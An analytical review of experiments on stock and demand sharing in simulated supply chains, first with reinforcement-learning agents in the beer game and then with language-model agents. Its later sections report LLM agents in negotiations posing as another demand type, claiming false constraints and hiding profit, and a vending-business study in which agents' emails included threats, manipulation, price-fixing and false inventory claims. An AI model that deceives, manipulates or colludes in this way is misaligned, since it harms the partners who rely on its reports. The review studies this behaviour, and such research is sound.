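A useful lie gets the other side to act in the liar's favor. A factory with 50 unsold units might claim to have 5, so that the retailer orders early to avoid a shortage. Under the partner penalty, a factory with 5 units might claim to have none, so that the retailer orders nothing that day and the factory avoids a stockout. Reporting a random number does neither reliably. It is babbling, which Garrido-Merchán equates with a channel that learning agents ignore, so the retailer should ignore it after enough training.

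A factory that sends random numbers should therefore do exactly as well as a silent one. Under low demand, however, the two firms together earned 93 less than with a silent factory under the own-profit rule and 153 less under the partner penalty. Deception can't explain these losses, because the random numbers carried no false message for the retailer to believe. The losses could come from an irrelevant input upsetting the agents' training, from chance variation in the results, or from both. Telling the truth changed the total by less than sending random numbers did, with a change of −67 under the own-profit rule and +14 under the partner penalty.

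The same reasoning applies to the finding that lies work best under high demand. The factory held about 30 units there and did not run out, so its stock never affected the retailer, even through the partner penalty, and reports about that stock could neither help nor mislead. The 0.9% gain from sending random numbers is most likely due to chance. The team acknowledges that its lies are simple and suggests that more strategic ones might benefit the factory more.

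The tables give averages but not how much the ten simulations varied. If the team trained the agents only once for each combination and then simulated them ten times, even a small spread would not show whether a new training run would give similar results. In the 2025 study, the five training runs gave similar results under high demand but varied more under low demand, even after learning had levelled off. The large effects in the 2026 study also occur under low demand.

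Two of the combinations appear in both studies, because a silent factory in the 2026 study is the same as a factory without messages in the 2025 study. If the settings did not change, these two combinations should give similar rewards in both.

| Low demand, no messages | Factory | Retailer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit, 2025 | 93 | 131 | 224 |
| Own profit, 2026 | 43 | −95 | −52 |
| Partner penalty, 2025 | 30 | 127 | 156 |
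| Partner penalty, 2026 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The own-profit totals differ by 276 between the two studies, about four times the largest effect of telling the truth. The penalty lowered the total by 68 in 2025 and raised it by 60 in 2026. Under the own-profit rule, the retailer earned more than the factory in one study and much less in the other. But average stock levels are nearly the same in both studies, so the chain probably did not change much. Either the team changed something in the reward or the learning settings, or results from this kind of training vary too much for smaller differences to support conclusions about messages.

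The rewards are also low. The best pair of agents in the 2026 study earned 22. Under the printed equations, the firms could earn about 276 if both kept 6 units, replaced each day what they had sold, and charged customers the maximum price, which does not reduce demand. Customers would pay about 360 over the game, and the firms would spend 72 on holding stock and 12 on buying it. A stock report might have a quite different effect if the agents had first learned to run the chain well without one.

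### A factory that chooses for itself

The free-choice rule is closest to a real firm's situation, because nobody forces the factory to be honest or silent. The table shows how often the factory agent chose each kind of message.

| Demand and reward rule | Truth | Silence | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, own profit | 19.0% | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| High, partner penalty | 25.5% | 38.6% | 36.0% |
| Low, own profit | 29.2% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
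| Low, partner penalty | 30.8% | 44.0% | 25.2% |

The factory did not settle on one kind of message in any of the four settings. Under low demand, an always-honest factory earned the most under both reward rules, but the factory that could choose told the truth less than a third of the time. Under the own-profit rule, it lied most often, although always lying was the worst fixed rule. Under the partner penalty, it earned 76 less than the always-honest factory.

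With these mixtures, the retailer had no way to tell which stock figures were true. About 55% of the figures the factory sent were true under the partner penalty with low demand, and about 32% were true under the own-profit rule with high demand.

The team compares the mixture to the "madman" strategy in international bargaining, in which a leader who seems irrational may frighten an opponent into concessions. The term comes from the memoirs of H. R. Haldeman, President Nixon's chief of staff. The comparison fits the experiment poorly because the madman needs a threat that the other side wants to avoid, and the factory has none. Under the printed rule, it can't even withhold a delivery. The team finds it strange that the strategy seemed to benefit the retailer but not the factory. It also offers a simpler explanation, that finding the best way to share data is hard for these agents and may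 require changes to their rewards or design.

The learning method supports the plainer explanation. Soft actor-critic gives an agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that when several actions seem equally attractive, the agent gives each the same probability. The probability of an action is proportional to

exp(estimated value ÷ temperature)

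where the temperature sets the size of the bonus. Three messages of equal value would each get a third. If truth were worth one temperature unit more than the others, its share would rise to 58%, and three units would raise it to 91%. Applied to the message alone, the most uneven split in the table, 41.3% lies against 19.0% truth, corresponds to a difference of less than 0.8 units. The agent apparently learned that the three messages were worth about the same to it, or never learned what they were worth.

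Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how even agents that share a reward can get stuck in babbling. A bonus for unpredictability makes this worse because it pushes the sender towards random messages. They report that their agents often failed to use the channel at all, but usually found a workable code once they started using it.

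Their remedy adds two bonuses to training. The sender earns one for sending different messages in different situations, and the receiver earns one for acting differently in response to different messages. In one test, the sender sees a handwritten digit and picks one of 20 symbols, and the receiver sees the symbol and a second digit and has to name the sum of the two digits. The bonuses made it easier for the agents to develop a code. But the bonuses don't make a code useful, and most ways of reacting to messages do harm while the sender's code is poor. Both agents in these tests shared a goal, unlike a factory and a retailer that each pursue their own profit.

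The two goals also suggest two ways to test whether the factory's messages meant anything, which the overall shares of truth, silence and lies can't show. The first is to compare the factory's choices at different stock levels. Lying mainly when it was short of stock, rather than equally often at every level, would show that the factory had learned a strategy. The second is to give the trained retailer different figures while keeping everything else the same, and check whether its orders change.

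### Committing to a rule in advance

Trained senders can learn a stable strategy when they have to commit to it. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) reports experiments in which the sender chooses a rule for its messages at the start of each episode. In one experiment, a professor recommends students to a recruiter who can't judge them. A third of the students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. In theory, the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. If the professor recommended more of the weak students, the recruiter would do better to hire nobody.

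The program that played the professor fixed its rule for 50 letters at a time, and the program that played the recruiter could see the rule. Over 200,000 letters, the professor settled on two rules. Under one, it recommended all the strong students and 45% of the weak ones. The other reversed the signal, so that a missing recommendation was the good sign, and the recruiter learned to read it that way. The professor earned an average of 0.54 per letter, compared with a theoretical best of 0.67.

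This is easier to learn than the factory's choice for two reasons. The recruiter knows how honest the professor is, so it can respond correctly to the same word under different rules. The professor can also compare the results of whole rules, whereas the factory has to judge one message at a time. A firm that connects its stock records to a retailer's computers for a year makes a similar commitment, unlike a factory agent that can switch between truth and random numbers.

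Sreenivas and Larson also calculate how honest a committed sender has to be. In their model of longer tasks, the sender recommends the action that is best for the receiver with probability p, and the one that is best for itself the rest of the time. The smallest p at which the receiver still follows the advice is

p = (reward alone − reward from selfish advice) ÷ (reward from honest advice − reward from selfish advice)

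Suppose a retailer earns 60 by deciding alone, 100 with honest advice and 20 with advice that serves only the factory. For the retailer to do at least as well by following the advice, the factory must be honest at least half the time, because (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.5. The more the retailer can earn alone, the more often the factory must be honest, so a retailer that could earn 80 alone would require honesty three-quarters of the time.

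The sender can also take a share of the receiver's reward in exchange for its information. If the share is large enough, full honesty becomes the sender's best choice, because it earns more when the receiver decides well. The programs learned to use these contracts, and the sender took much of what the receiver gained from the information. It took more when the receiver could observe little for itself.

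## Language-model agents that are shown everyone's stock

The factory agent in the previous experiments chose its own messages, and in *MANGO Arena* (2026) language-model agents write messages to one another. Researchers have also run the beer game with language models and decided what the agents would see, so every shared figure was true. Two of these studies, both from 2026, had conflicting results. In one, showing every agent the whole chain's stock steadied orders and lowered costs for all four teams of models. In the other, sharing stock figures helped little and often made orders swing more. The models date from 2022 to 2025 and stronger ones have since appeared, so their scores do not indicate what language models can do now.

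### Four agents with the whole chain in view

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested teams that used the same language model in all four positions. Customer demand was random between 0 and 8 cases, as in Croson and Donohue's experiment, but the game lasted 20 periods instead of 48. The weaker models were DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025), and the stronger ones were DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), which work through a problem at length before answering. Each team played 32 games with stock hidden and 32 in which the prompt listed every stage's on-hand stock and backorders each period.

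| Team | Median order variance, hidden | Median order variance, shown | p-value | Chain's cost, hidden | Chain's cost, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | <0.001 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 0.042 | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 0.044 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 0.018 | 567 | 412 |

Sharing stock information lowered the median variance by between 10% and 41%, about the same range as in the three samples of students. It lowered costs by between 9% and 27%. The mean variance also fell in every team, for example from 39.4 to 20.2 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.4 to 13.7 with GPT-5.

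These p-values, like Croson and Donohue's, make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. The ones Jiang and colleagues report for the means of the two DeepSeek teams match a test that treats all 128 agents as independent and counts only differences in the expected direction.

The typical agent was not much steadier than the typical student. With stock hidden, the agent teams' median variances ranged from 12 to 23, compared with 20 and 31 in the two replication samples. But the agents avoided very large orders, and their highest mean variance was 58, while the students' means reached the thousands. The agents' games were also shorter, which left less time for swings to build up.

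The agents undercounted goods on order in every configuration, with and without sharing. Seeing the other stages' stock did not correct this error in people either. A programmed rule that tracks recent demand showed no significant bullwhip effect in the same game, so the agents were causing much of the effect that sharing reduced. Using a stronger model also cut costs more than sharing did. In both model families, the stronger model with stock hidden ran the chain at lower cost than the weaker model with stock shown, though the difference was small for GPT.

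### One strong model among three weaker ones

Jiang and colleagues also placed a single stronger model in a team of weaker ones, trying each of the four positions. When stock was hidden, a stronger wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer lowered its own cost but raised the chain's total cost above that of the all-weak team and increased order variance. Only a stronger retailer helped the chain, and the benefit was moderate.

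The researchers blame short-sightedness and self-interest. Each agent's task was to minimise its own cost, and a stronger agent did this better with the distorted orders it received. But the retailer sees what customers buy, and if it orders steadily, every stage upstream receives steadier orders.

When all the stages could see everyone's stock, order variance fell in every mixed team, although the drop was not significant at every position. The benefit was greater upstream in the DeepSeek teams and downstream in the GPT teams. Individual agents no longer saved money at the others' expense. The chain's cost was lowest when all four agents were strong and could see everyone's stock.

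### A coordinator that passes on selected data

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues add a coordinator, an agent that sees the whole chain and passes selected data to the others but places no orders. Customer demand follows the classic beer game pattern, jumping once from 4 to 8 cases a week. The table gives the chain's average cost in a 20-week game. It also shows the effect of a spending cap, which limits an agent's orders to a fixed budget.

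| Model | Nothing shared | Current customer demand shared | Spending cap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

Long and colleagues call the last model Qwen-3 4B (April 2025) in their text, but their cost table lists Qwen2.5 3B (September 2024).

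Telling every agent the current week's customer demand lowered costs for all four models, by 7% to 38%. The smaller reductions could be due to chance. In a 25-week version of the game, the cost of identical runs had a standard deviation of 45% of the mean for GPT-5 mini and 26% for Qwen. An average over 30 runs would be uncertain by about 8% for GPT-5 mini and 5% for Qwen, so GPT-5 mini's 18% reduction is borderline and Qwen's 7% reduction is well within the noise. The 38% reduction for GPT-4o mini, whose costs varied much less from run to run, is larger than the noise.

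For three of the four models, the cap saved at least as much as sharing demand data. With the cap in place, sharing demand data saved GPT-5 mini less than 1% more. Much of the data's benefit for that model apparently came from preventing panic orders, which the cap also prevents.

Long and colleagues then added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied. This lowered GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, to 2,171, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. The researchers think the extra data distracted these models. The demand pattern may also have contributed, because demand jumped only once. After the jump, the latest figure was a perfect forecast, while a summary of the weeks around the jump included variation that never recurred.

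Long and colleagues report that data such as inventory positions and goods on order "provided limited benefits and often exacerbated the bullwhip effect", but they give no figures and do not say whose stock the agents saw. The team's online version of the game, *The GenAI Beer Distribution Game Simulator*, has one setting that gives players an analysis of goods on order and inventory position, and a separate one that gives them the inventory position of the stage downstream. The first may cover only the player's own stage. If so, part of the finding is about agents making poor use of their own records, not about sharing.

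### Identical runs that end differently

Long and colleagues ran the Qwen team 30 times with the same demand, prompt and rules, and got different orders each time. They call the growth of these differences the "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured from how orders vary between weeks within one run, whereas the agent bullwhip is measured from how the same stage's orders in the same week vary between runs. In week 15, the retailer's order hardly differed between runs, but the spread widened at each stage upstream. It also widened over time, because an unusual order changes the stock that later decisions depend on.

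They separate two sources of variation in an order:

variance of orders = variance caused by demand + variance that remains when demand is fixed

Sharing customer demand addresses the first term, but the second comes from the agents' own decisions. To isolate the second term, the researchers had customers buy exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, and more so upstream, although the agents had nothing left to learn about demand.

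A simple model shows how these differences grow. Suppose each stage follows a base-stock policy but sets its target slightly wrong each week, by a random error with a variance of 1. If the target is one case too high this week and correct the next, the stage orders one case too many now and one too few next week. Each stage therefore adds a variance of 2 to its own orders. The stage above treats these errors as changes in demand and revises its own target in response. In the model by Long and colleagues, this multiplies the variance at each step by at least

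1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks that the target covers and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.6.

The same equations also cover the case where every stage bases its forecast on shared customer demand instead. Each stage then stops mistaking its customer's errors for changes in demand, but it still has to replace what its customer orders, including the errors. The table gives the variance of orders when customers buy the same amount every week.

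| Stage | Forecast from incoming orders (at least) | Forecast from shared customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.0 | 2 |
| Wholesaler | 7.2 | 4 |
| Distributor | 20.7 | 6 |
| Factory | 55.9 | 8 |

Sharing demand data can therefore greatly slow the growth but not stop it. Sharing stock data cannot stop it either, because it does not make anyone's target more consistent. Long and colleagues acknowledge that real language models do not follow this formula, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

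Using the most common answer from 10 or 100 model samples for each decision did not make the runs more alike. The most common of 100 answers can vary in the same situation only if the model gives several order quantities almost the same probability. The researchers conclude that the agents lack a stable ordering policy, which averaging cannot provide.

Long and colleagues trained a single Qwen model on simulated games, using the experience of all four stages, then had a copy run each stage using only that stage's data. The average cost of a 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of the worst of 30 runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When each stage trained its own model on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The researchers attribute the improvement to feedback from the whole system. But in the successful version they report, training scored each order by its own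 stage's later costs, so the stages shared a model and its experience more than a common goal. As with the trained agents described earlier, pooling the stages' data in training reduced the need to share live data.

### Eleven models with the same demand

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested whether language models reproduce the results of nine experiments on people, including Croson and Donohue's. For each of 11 models, they simulated 11 teams with stock hidden and 11 with stock shown, in 48-week games with demand from 0 to 8. Every agent's objective was to minimise the team's cost. When stock was shown, agents saw everyone's inventory position rather than on-hand stock and backorders.

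Sharing stock information significantly reduced order variance (p < 0.01, the researchers' threshold) for only two models, GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4o mini. One passage also lists Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), but the tables contradict it. DeepSeek-V3, which had improved clearly in Jiang and colleagues' game, did not improve here.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each stage separately for a fall in variance. A p-value above 0.99 in this test is strong evidence of a rise. The following tally counts falls and rises by the same 1% standard.

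| Stage | Models whose variance fell | Models whose variance rose | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wholesaler | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Distributor | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Factory | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Sharing stock information hurt more often than it helped. For Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) and Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024), variance rose at all four stages. With GPT-4 (March 2023), the retailer and wholesaler ordered more steadily when stock was shared, but the factory ordered more erratically, and the distributor probably did too. Human players showed the reverse pattern, with distributors and factories gaining most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that upstream agents find shared figures harder to interpret because delays and backorders have piled up by the time orders reach them.

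### Why the results conflict

Differences in what the studies measured do not explain their conflicting results. In Jiang and colleagues' games, order variance and costs both fell with sharing, although sharing could in principle steady orders and still raise costs, for example if agents kept too little stock.

The demand pattern is not the main reason either, since Jiang's team and Zhang's team used the same distribution and got different results. It does help explain why seeing customer demand was so useful in Long and colleagues' game. Demand in that game changes once, permanently, and without sharing, the factory learns of the change only after it has passed through the orders of three other stages. When demand is drawn independently each week, this week's figure does not help predict next week's.

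The choice of model matters, but not in a consistent way. GPT-4 did not gain from sharing in Zhang and colleagues' test or in a 2024 test by Samuel Kirshner that Jiang and colleagues cite (p = 0.573). GPT-4o mini gained from extra information in both studies that used it. It incurred the highest costs of the four models in the coordinator's game, so it had the most room to improve. But DeepSeek-V3 gained in one study and not in another, and GPT-5 gained more than the weaker GPT-4.1.

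Part of the disagreement is statistical. Zhang and colleagues had a third as many agents per condition as Jiang and colleagues and set a stricter standard for success. Only one of the four teams in Jiang's study, DeepSeek-V3, would meet it. This can explain why Zhang and colleagues found few gains, but not why they found so many increases in variance.

A difference in the prompts may matter more. When stock was hidden, Jiang and colleagues told each agent to decide only from its own local state. When stock was visible, they added the instruction "Please use this shared information to make globally optimal decisions." The shared version therefore changed the agents' goal as well as their data, and an agent that aims to help the whole chain might order more steadily even without new figures. Zhang's agents had the team's cost as their objective in both versions, so that comparison better isolates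 the effect of sharing stock information, and most of the agents did not gain from it.

Instructions can change the effect of sharing. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), an earlier paper that shares two authors with Jiang and colleagues' study, tested agents with different attitudes to risk. Sharing cut the manufacturer's bullwhip ratio from 109 to 6.3 for risk-neutral agents and from about 54,000 to 378 for risk-averse ones. For risk-seeking agents, it cut the manufacturer's ratio from 246 to 112 but raised the retailer's from 1.5 to 2.4 and the wholesaler's from 6.1 to 9.3.

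Which stock figure the agents see may also matter. Inventory position is the right figure for predicting the orders of a partner that follows a base-stock policy. But these agents undercount goods on order, so they react mostly to what is on the shelf. Suppose a wholesaler has an empty shelf and 16 cases on the way. Its inventory position of 16 suggests that it has enough stock, but if it neglects the cases on the way, it will place a large order. A distributor that sees the empty shelf is more likely to predict that order. Jiang's agents saw on-hand stock and backorders, while Zhang's and, it seems, Long's saw inventory positions.

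Other differences point the same way but are harder to weigh. Jiang's agents wrote out their reasoning before each order, but Zhang's did not in the main test. Zhang's agents could also consult their own past orders and deliveries, whereas Jiang's received a fresh description of the current state each period, so seeing the other stages' stock may have given Jiang's agents more new information. Long and colleagues' prompt names the Beer Distribution Game, whose jump in demand is famous, and a model that recalls the jump has less to learn from its partners. The prompt in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* leaves out the game's name to limit this.

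Jiang and colleagues could separate the effects of the two changes in their prompt by running one more set of games, in which agents are told to aim for the best result for the whole chain but cannot see its stock. If those agents ordered as steadily as the ones that saw everything, the benefit would come from the instruction, and a firm could get it without sharing its stock records.

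## Language-model agents that choose what to tell

In experiments that showed language-model agents everyone's stock, researchers chose which figures the agents saw. A firm that lets a model write to its suppliers and customers also lets the model choose what to tell them. A few recent experiments give agents that choice, but none set out to measure what a firm gains or loses by revealing its stock.

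### A message board for four companies

In *MANGO Arena*, which Sara Amar of Bowling Green State University released in November 2026, four agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods. Each starts with 24 units and $2,500, sees only its own records, and is scored on its own final cash and stock. Customers buy about 12 units a period. An order normally takes three periods to arrive, and a company that runs short loses the sale. After ordering, each agent can post a public message of up to 200 characters, which the others read in the next period.

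Amar tested three small models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Each made 288 decisions over six games, three of which included a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods. The rules allowed agents to share information but did not require it, and between 170 and 207 of each model's 288 messages (59% to 72%) matched a keyword screen for sharing orders, stock or forecasts. A screen for hoarding flagged five messages in total, and Amar read them and found them all harmless.

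The agents had little reason to be secretive, because prices are fixed and each company has one customer and no rival. The required answer format also includes a message, which encourages agents to write something. The screen looks for words and does not compare stated stock levels with the real ones, so it can't show whether the messages were true. Amar has published every logged decision, so other researchers could check.

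The orders still varied far more than customer demand. The table gives the average bullwhip ratio in games without the fire. Neither of the two scripted rules sends or reads messages. The pass-through rule orders whatever the company's customer ordered, and the base-stock rule updates its target with a forecast.

| Who places the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
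| Pass-through rule | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Base-stock rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

Much of the variation came from batching. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game has no fixed cost of ordering. Messages about orders could do little to help the next company up the chain, because each message arrives with the order it describes, one period later. If the retailer posts its order, the distributor learns nothing new, though the factory and the supplier hear of it early. The distributor would learn more from stock figures and forecasts.

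### Identical games with different results

Every game had the message board, so these games cannot show whether the messages steadied the orders, made them worse or had no effect. Amar plans to add a version without the board.

Even with that version, three demand sequences would be too few. Amar reran Luna's games with the same prompts, settings and customer demand. The table shows the bullwhip ratios for the games with the fire.

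| Demand sequence | Factory, run 1 | Factory, run 2 | Supplier, run 1 | Supplier, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |
| Average | 59.5 | 99.4 | 36.2 | 85.4 |

With the first demand sequence, the supplier's ratio was 17 times as high in the second run as in the first. This resembles the "agent bullwhip" in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, where small differences between identical runs grew as they moved upstream. The choice of run also changes the conclusion about the fire, which seemed to multiply the factory's ratio by about six in the second run but make almost no difference in the first.

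The spread of these six supplier ratios allows a rough estimate of the sample size needed. If the message board halved the supplier's ratio, researchers would need about 50 games with the board and 50 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Technical failures can also be mistaken for agents' decisions. In the first run, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and eight of Luna's failed, and the program treated each failure as an order of zero units, which inflated the bullwhip ratios. The fire games in the table had no failed calls, so the differences between Luna's two runs come from the model.

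### Saying how an order would change

The content of the messages may matter more than their number. In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for agents to communicate in a 20-week beer game in which customer demand doubles in week 4. All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024.

In the ordinary version, neighbouring agents told each other what they had ordered and why, as in "Ordering 12 units because inventory is low." Their orders kept overshooting and undershooting for more than ten weeks after the change in demand. In the other version, agents also shared what the researchers call sensitivities, which are statements of how their orders would change under new conditions, such as a change of 15 units if demand rose by 10%.

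Each week then went as follows:

1. Each agent received its neighbours' orders and sensitivities.
2. A language model combined the sensitivities into a few settings for that agent, such as a target stock level and a factor for adjusting orders.
3. The agent used these settings to choose its order, and wrote its own sensitivities.
4. It sent both to its neighbours.

Orders settled within three or four weeks, and the chain's cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251, or by 42%.

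Stating a sensitivity can help a partner plan. Suppose a retailer that normally orders 4 cases sells 8, runs short and orders 16. If it says only that its stock is low, the wholesaler still doesn't know whether to expect 16 again. If it adds that it will go back to 8 once its shelf is full, the wholesaler can plan for 8. A sensitivity is part of the sender's ordering rule, so stating it should also ease the distrust people showed toward their partners in the experiments.

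However, the protocol also gave each agent a target stock level, as in a base-stock policy, and the target alone might have steadied the orders. Chopra and colleagues did not test that. They also did not include a version without messages, so the results don't show whether ordinary messages were better than none. They ran each version only three to five times. The 42% saving is probably too large to be chance, but a smaller difference could be. For example, when a formula combined numerical sensitivities instead, the cost was $4,680, about 10% higher than with written ones.

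Chopra and colleagues assume that all agents are cooperative and leave false sensitivities to future work. In a supply chain, a retailer that expected a shortage could be tempted to exaggerate how much its order would rise, so that its supplier built up stock for it. The researchers did test the protocol in a game with conflicting interests, in which 12 companies fish the same waters. The fish stock stayed above the critical level two seasons longer than with ordinary messages, but it still declined.

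### Buyers who know their own demand

The closest evidence on withholding comes from price negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. The seller makes each unit for $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether its average demand is 80 units or 40, though the seller knows that the two are equally likely. The main experiment covered 2,160 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each bargaining with a copy of itself.

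The prompts described the game but did not tell buyers whether to reveal their demand. The table gives the average share of a buyer's messages in a negotiation in each category.

| Buyer's message | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| States its demand type truthfully | 27.2% | 21.3% |
| Implies it truthfully | 21.0% | 30.8% |
| Avoids the subject | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Poses as the other type | 4.0% | 1.4% |

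Buyers were about as likely to avoid the subject as to tell the truth, and they seldom lied. High-demand buyers lied more often, as theory predicts, because a seller that knows demand is high can charge more.

Withholding information from messages did not hide much, because the quantities buyers requested revealed their demand. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand asked for 41.6. A retailer's order can reveal its stock in the same way.

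The low rate of lying is also weak evidence of honesty, because lying would rarely have increased profit. The two firms can earn about $2,160 together by trading 80 units when demand is high, and about $960 by trading 40 when it is low. Suppose the seller takes half of the joint profit in each case. A buyer with high demand earns $1,080 if it reports this truthfully. If it claims low demand, it gets 40 units for $1,680 and resells them all for $2,400, a profit of only $720. Lying would be more profitable only if the seller took more than about 80% of the joint profit in each case.

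When delay costs the buyer much more than it costs the seller, the seller would in theory take about 87% of the profit. The models split profits more evenly, and buyers in this setting kept about 40%. High-demand buyers also posed as the other type least often here, although in theory they had the strongest incentive to do so.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the messages into categories. Liang and Xu chose it because its maker, Anthropic, had no model in the experiment, but its judgments may still be wrong. When it read the buyers' private reasoning as well as their messages, it classified 13.8% of high-demand buyers' turns as posing, compared with the 4.0% of messages it had classified as deceptive. Some buyers may have posed through their offers rather than their words, or the classification may depend on which text the model reads. By the broader measure, the strongest models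 posed in 11.1% of turns and the weakest in 4.5%.

Liang and Xu also used the same model to check for other gaps between what buyers and sellers wrote and what they reasoned in private. By its count, they concealed or understated their profit in 14.1% of turns and claimed a constraint that didn't exist in 9.4%. Falsely claiming that a warehouse is nearly empty would be an example of the second. Liang and Xu treat these rates as exploratory because no human checked them.

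Unlike *MANGO Arena*, this study also tested agents that could exchange only numerical offers. Without messages, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of possible joint profit that the agents achieved fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The buyers' average share of the profit hardly changed, but the effect varied widely between models. With GPT-4o mini on both sides, the buyers' share rose from 40% to 64%, so that model's sellers had apparently benefited considerably from talking. The comparison measures the effect of all language, including persuasion and appeals to fairness, not just disclosure.

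### Forecasts that nobody can check

In the forecast experiment of Özer and colleagues, people sent informative reports and others believed them, even though nothing stopped the senders from lying. Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment with the same 11 models that had mostly failed to benefit from shared stock information in the beer game. For each model, they simulated 40 manufacturers and 40 suppliers over 30 rounds and told the agents to maximise profit.

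Demand averages 250 units. The manufacturer's private forecast, which it may misreport, is up to 150 units above or below that average, and actual demand falls within 75 units of the forecast. For each unit sold, the manufacturer earns 25 and the supplier earns 75. The supplier pays 60 for each unit of capacity.

The manufacturer can profit considerably by lying about its forecast. Suppose the forecast is 100 units below average. If the manufacturer reports this and the supplier believes it, the supplier's best capacity is 105 units. If the manufacturer instead reports 100 units above average, a trusting supplier builds 305. The manufacturer's expected profit rises from 2,550 to 3,750, while the supplier's falls from 1,350 to a loss of 7,050.

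The table shows how strongly messages followed forecasts and capacity followed messages. For example, a coefficient of 0.4 between forecasts and messages means that messages rose by 40 units on average when forecasts rose by 100. The last column is the product of the other two and shows how much of a change in the forecast reached the supplier's capacity decision.

| Model | Forecast to message | Message to capacity | Forecast to capacity |
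|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.870 | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.962 | 0.399 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.988 | 0.352 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.555 | 0.281 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.394 | 0.229 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.425 | 0.202 | 0.09 |

The manufacturer's messages carried information in all 11 models, and the supplier responded to it in all but the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B. If the messages were babbling, every coefficient would be zero and the supplier would always build about 159 units. In every row of the table, more information was lost when the supplier set its capacity than when the manufacturer wrote its message.

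A coefficient near 1 does not prove that a manufacturer was honest. A manufacturer that added 50 units to every forecast would also have a coefficient of 1, and a supplier that knew this could subtract the 50. The low coefficients of the GPT models mean that their reports for good and bad forecasts were closer together than the forecasts themselves. The models may have inflated the bad forecasts, but the coefficients alone are not enough to establish this.

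The supplier figures are also uncertain. A more detailed analysis in the same study gives 0.72 instead of 0.634 for Qwen2.5 72B, and 0.62 instead of 0.399 for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents could see the results of earlier rounds, so some manufacturers may have been honest to protect their reputation. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and their training data may include descriptions of the original experiment, which appeared in 2011.

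### When a false stock report would pay

No agent in these experiments profits from misreporting its stock. The factory in *Sharing is caring* (2026) could lie about its stock, but it was a trained program rather than a language model, and its lies were random numbers. No published experiment seems to have tested language-model agents in a supply chain where a false stock figure would earn them money.

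Evidence from other settings suggests that the incentive would matter. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied systems that assign participants to places according to their stated preferences. The agents told the truth almost every time under a rule that gave them nothing to gain by lying, but misreported extensively under one that rewarded false preferences.

The closest case involving stock is a simulated year of competition between vending-machine businesses. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails that agents using 13 different models sent to their rivals. The agents were instructed to run a profitable business, and the instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. A program checked factual claims, including claims about inventory, against the simulator's records.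 The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, a category that covers threats, manipulation, price-fixing and, most commonly, false claims.

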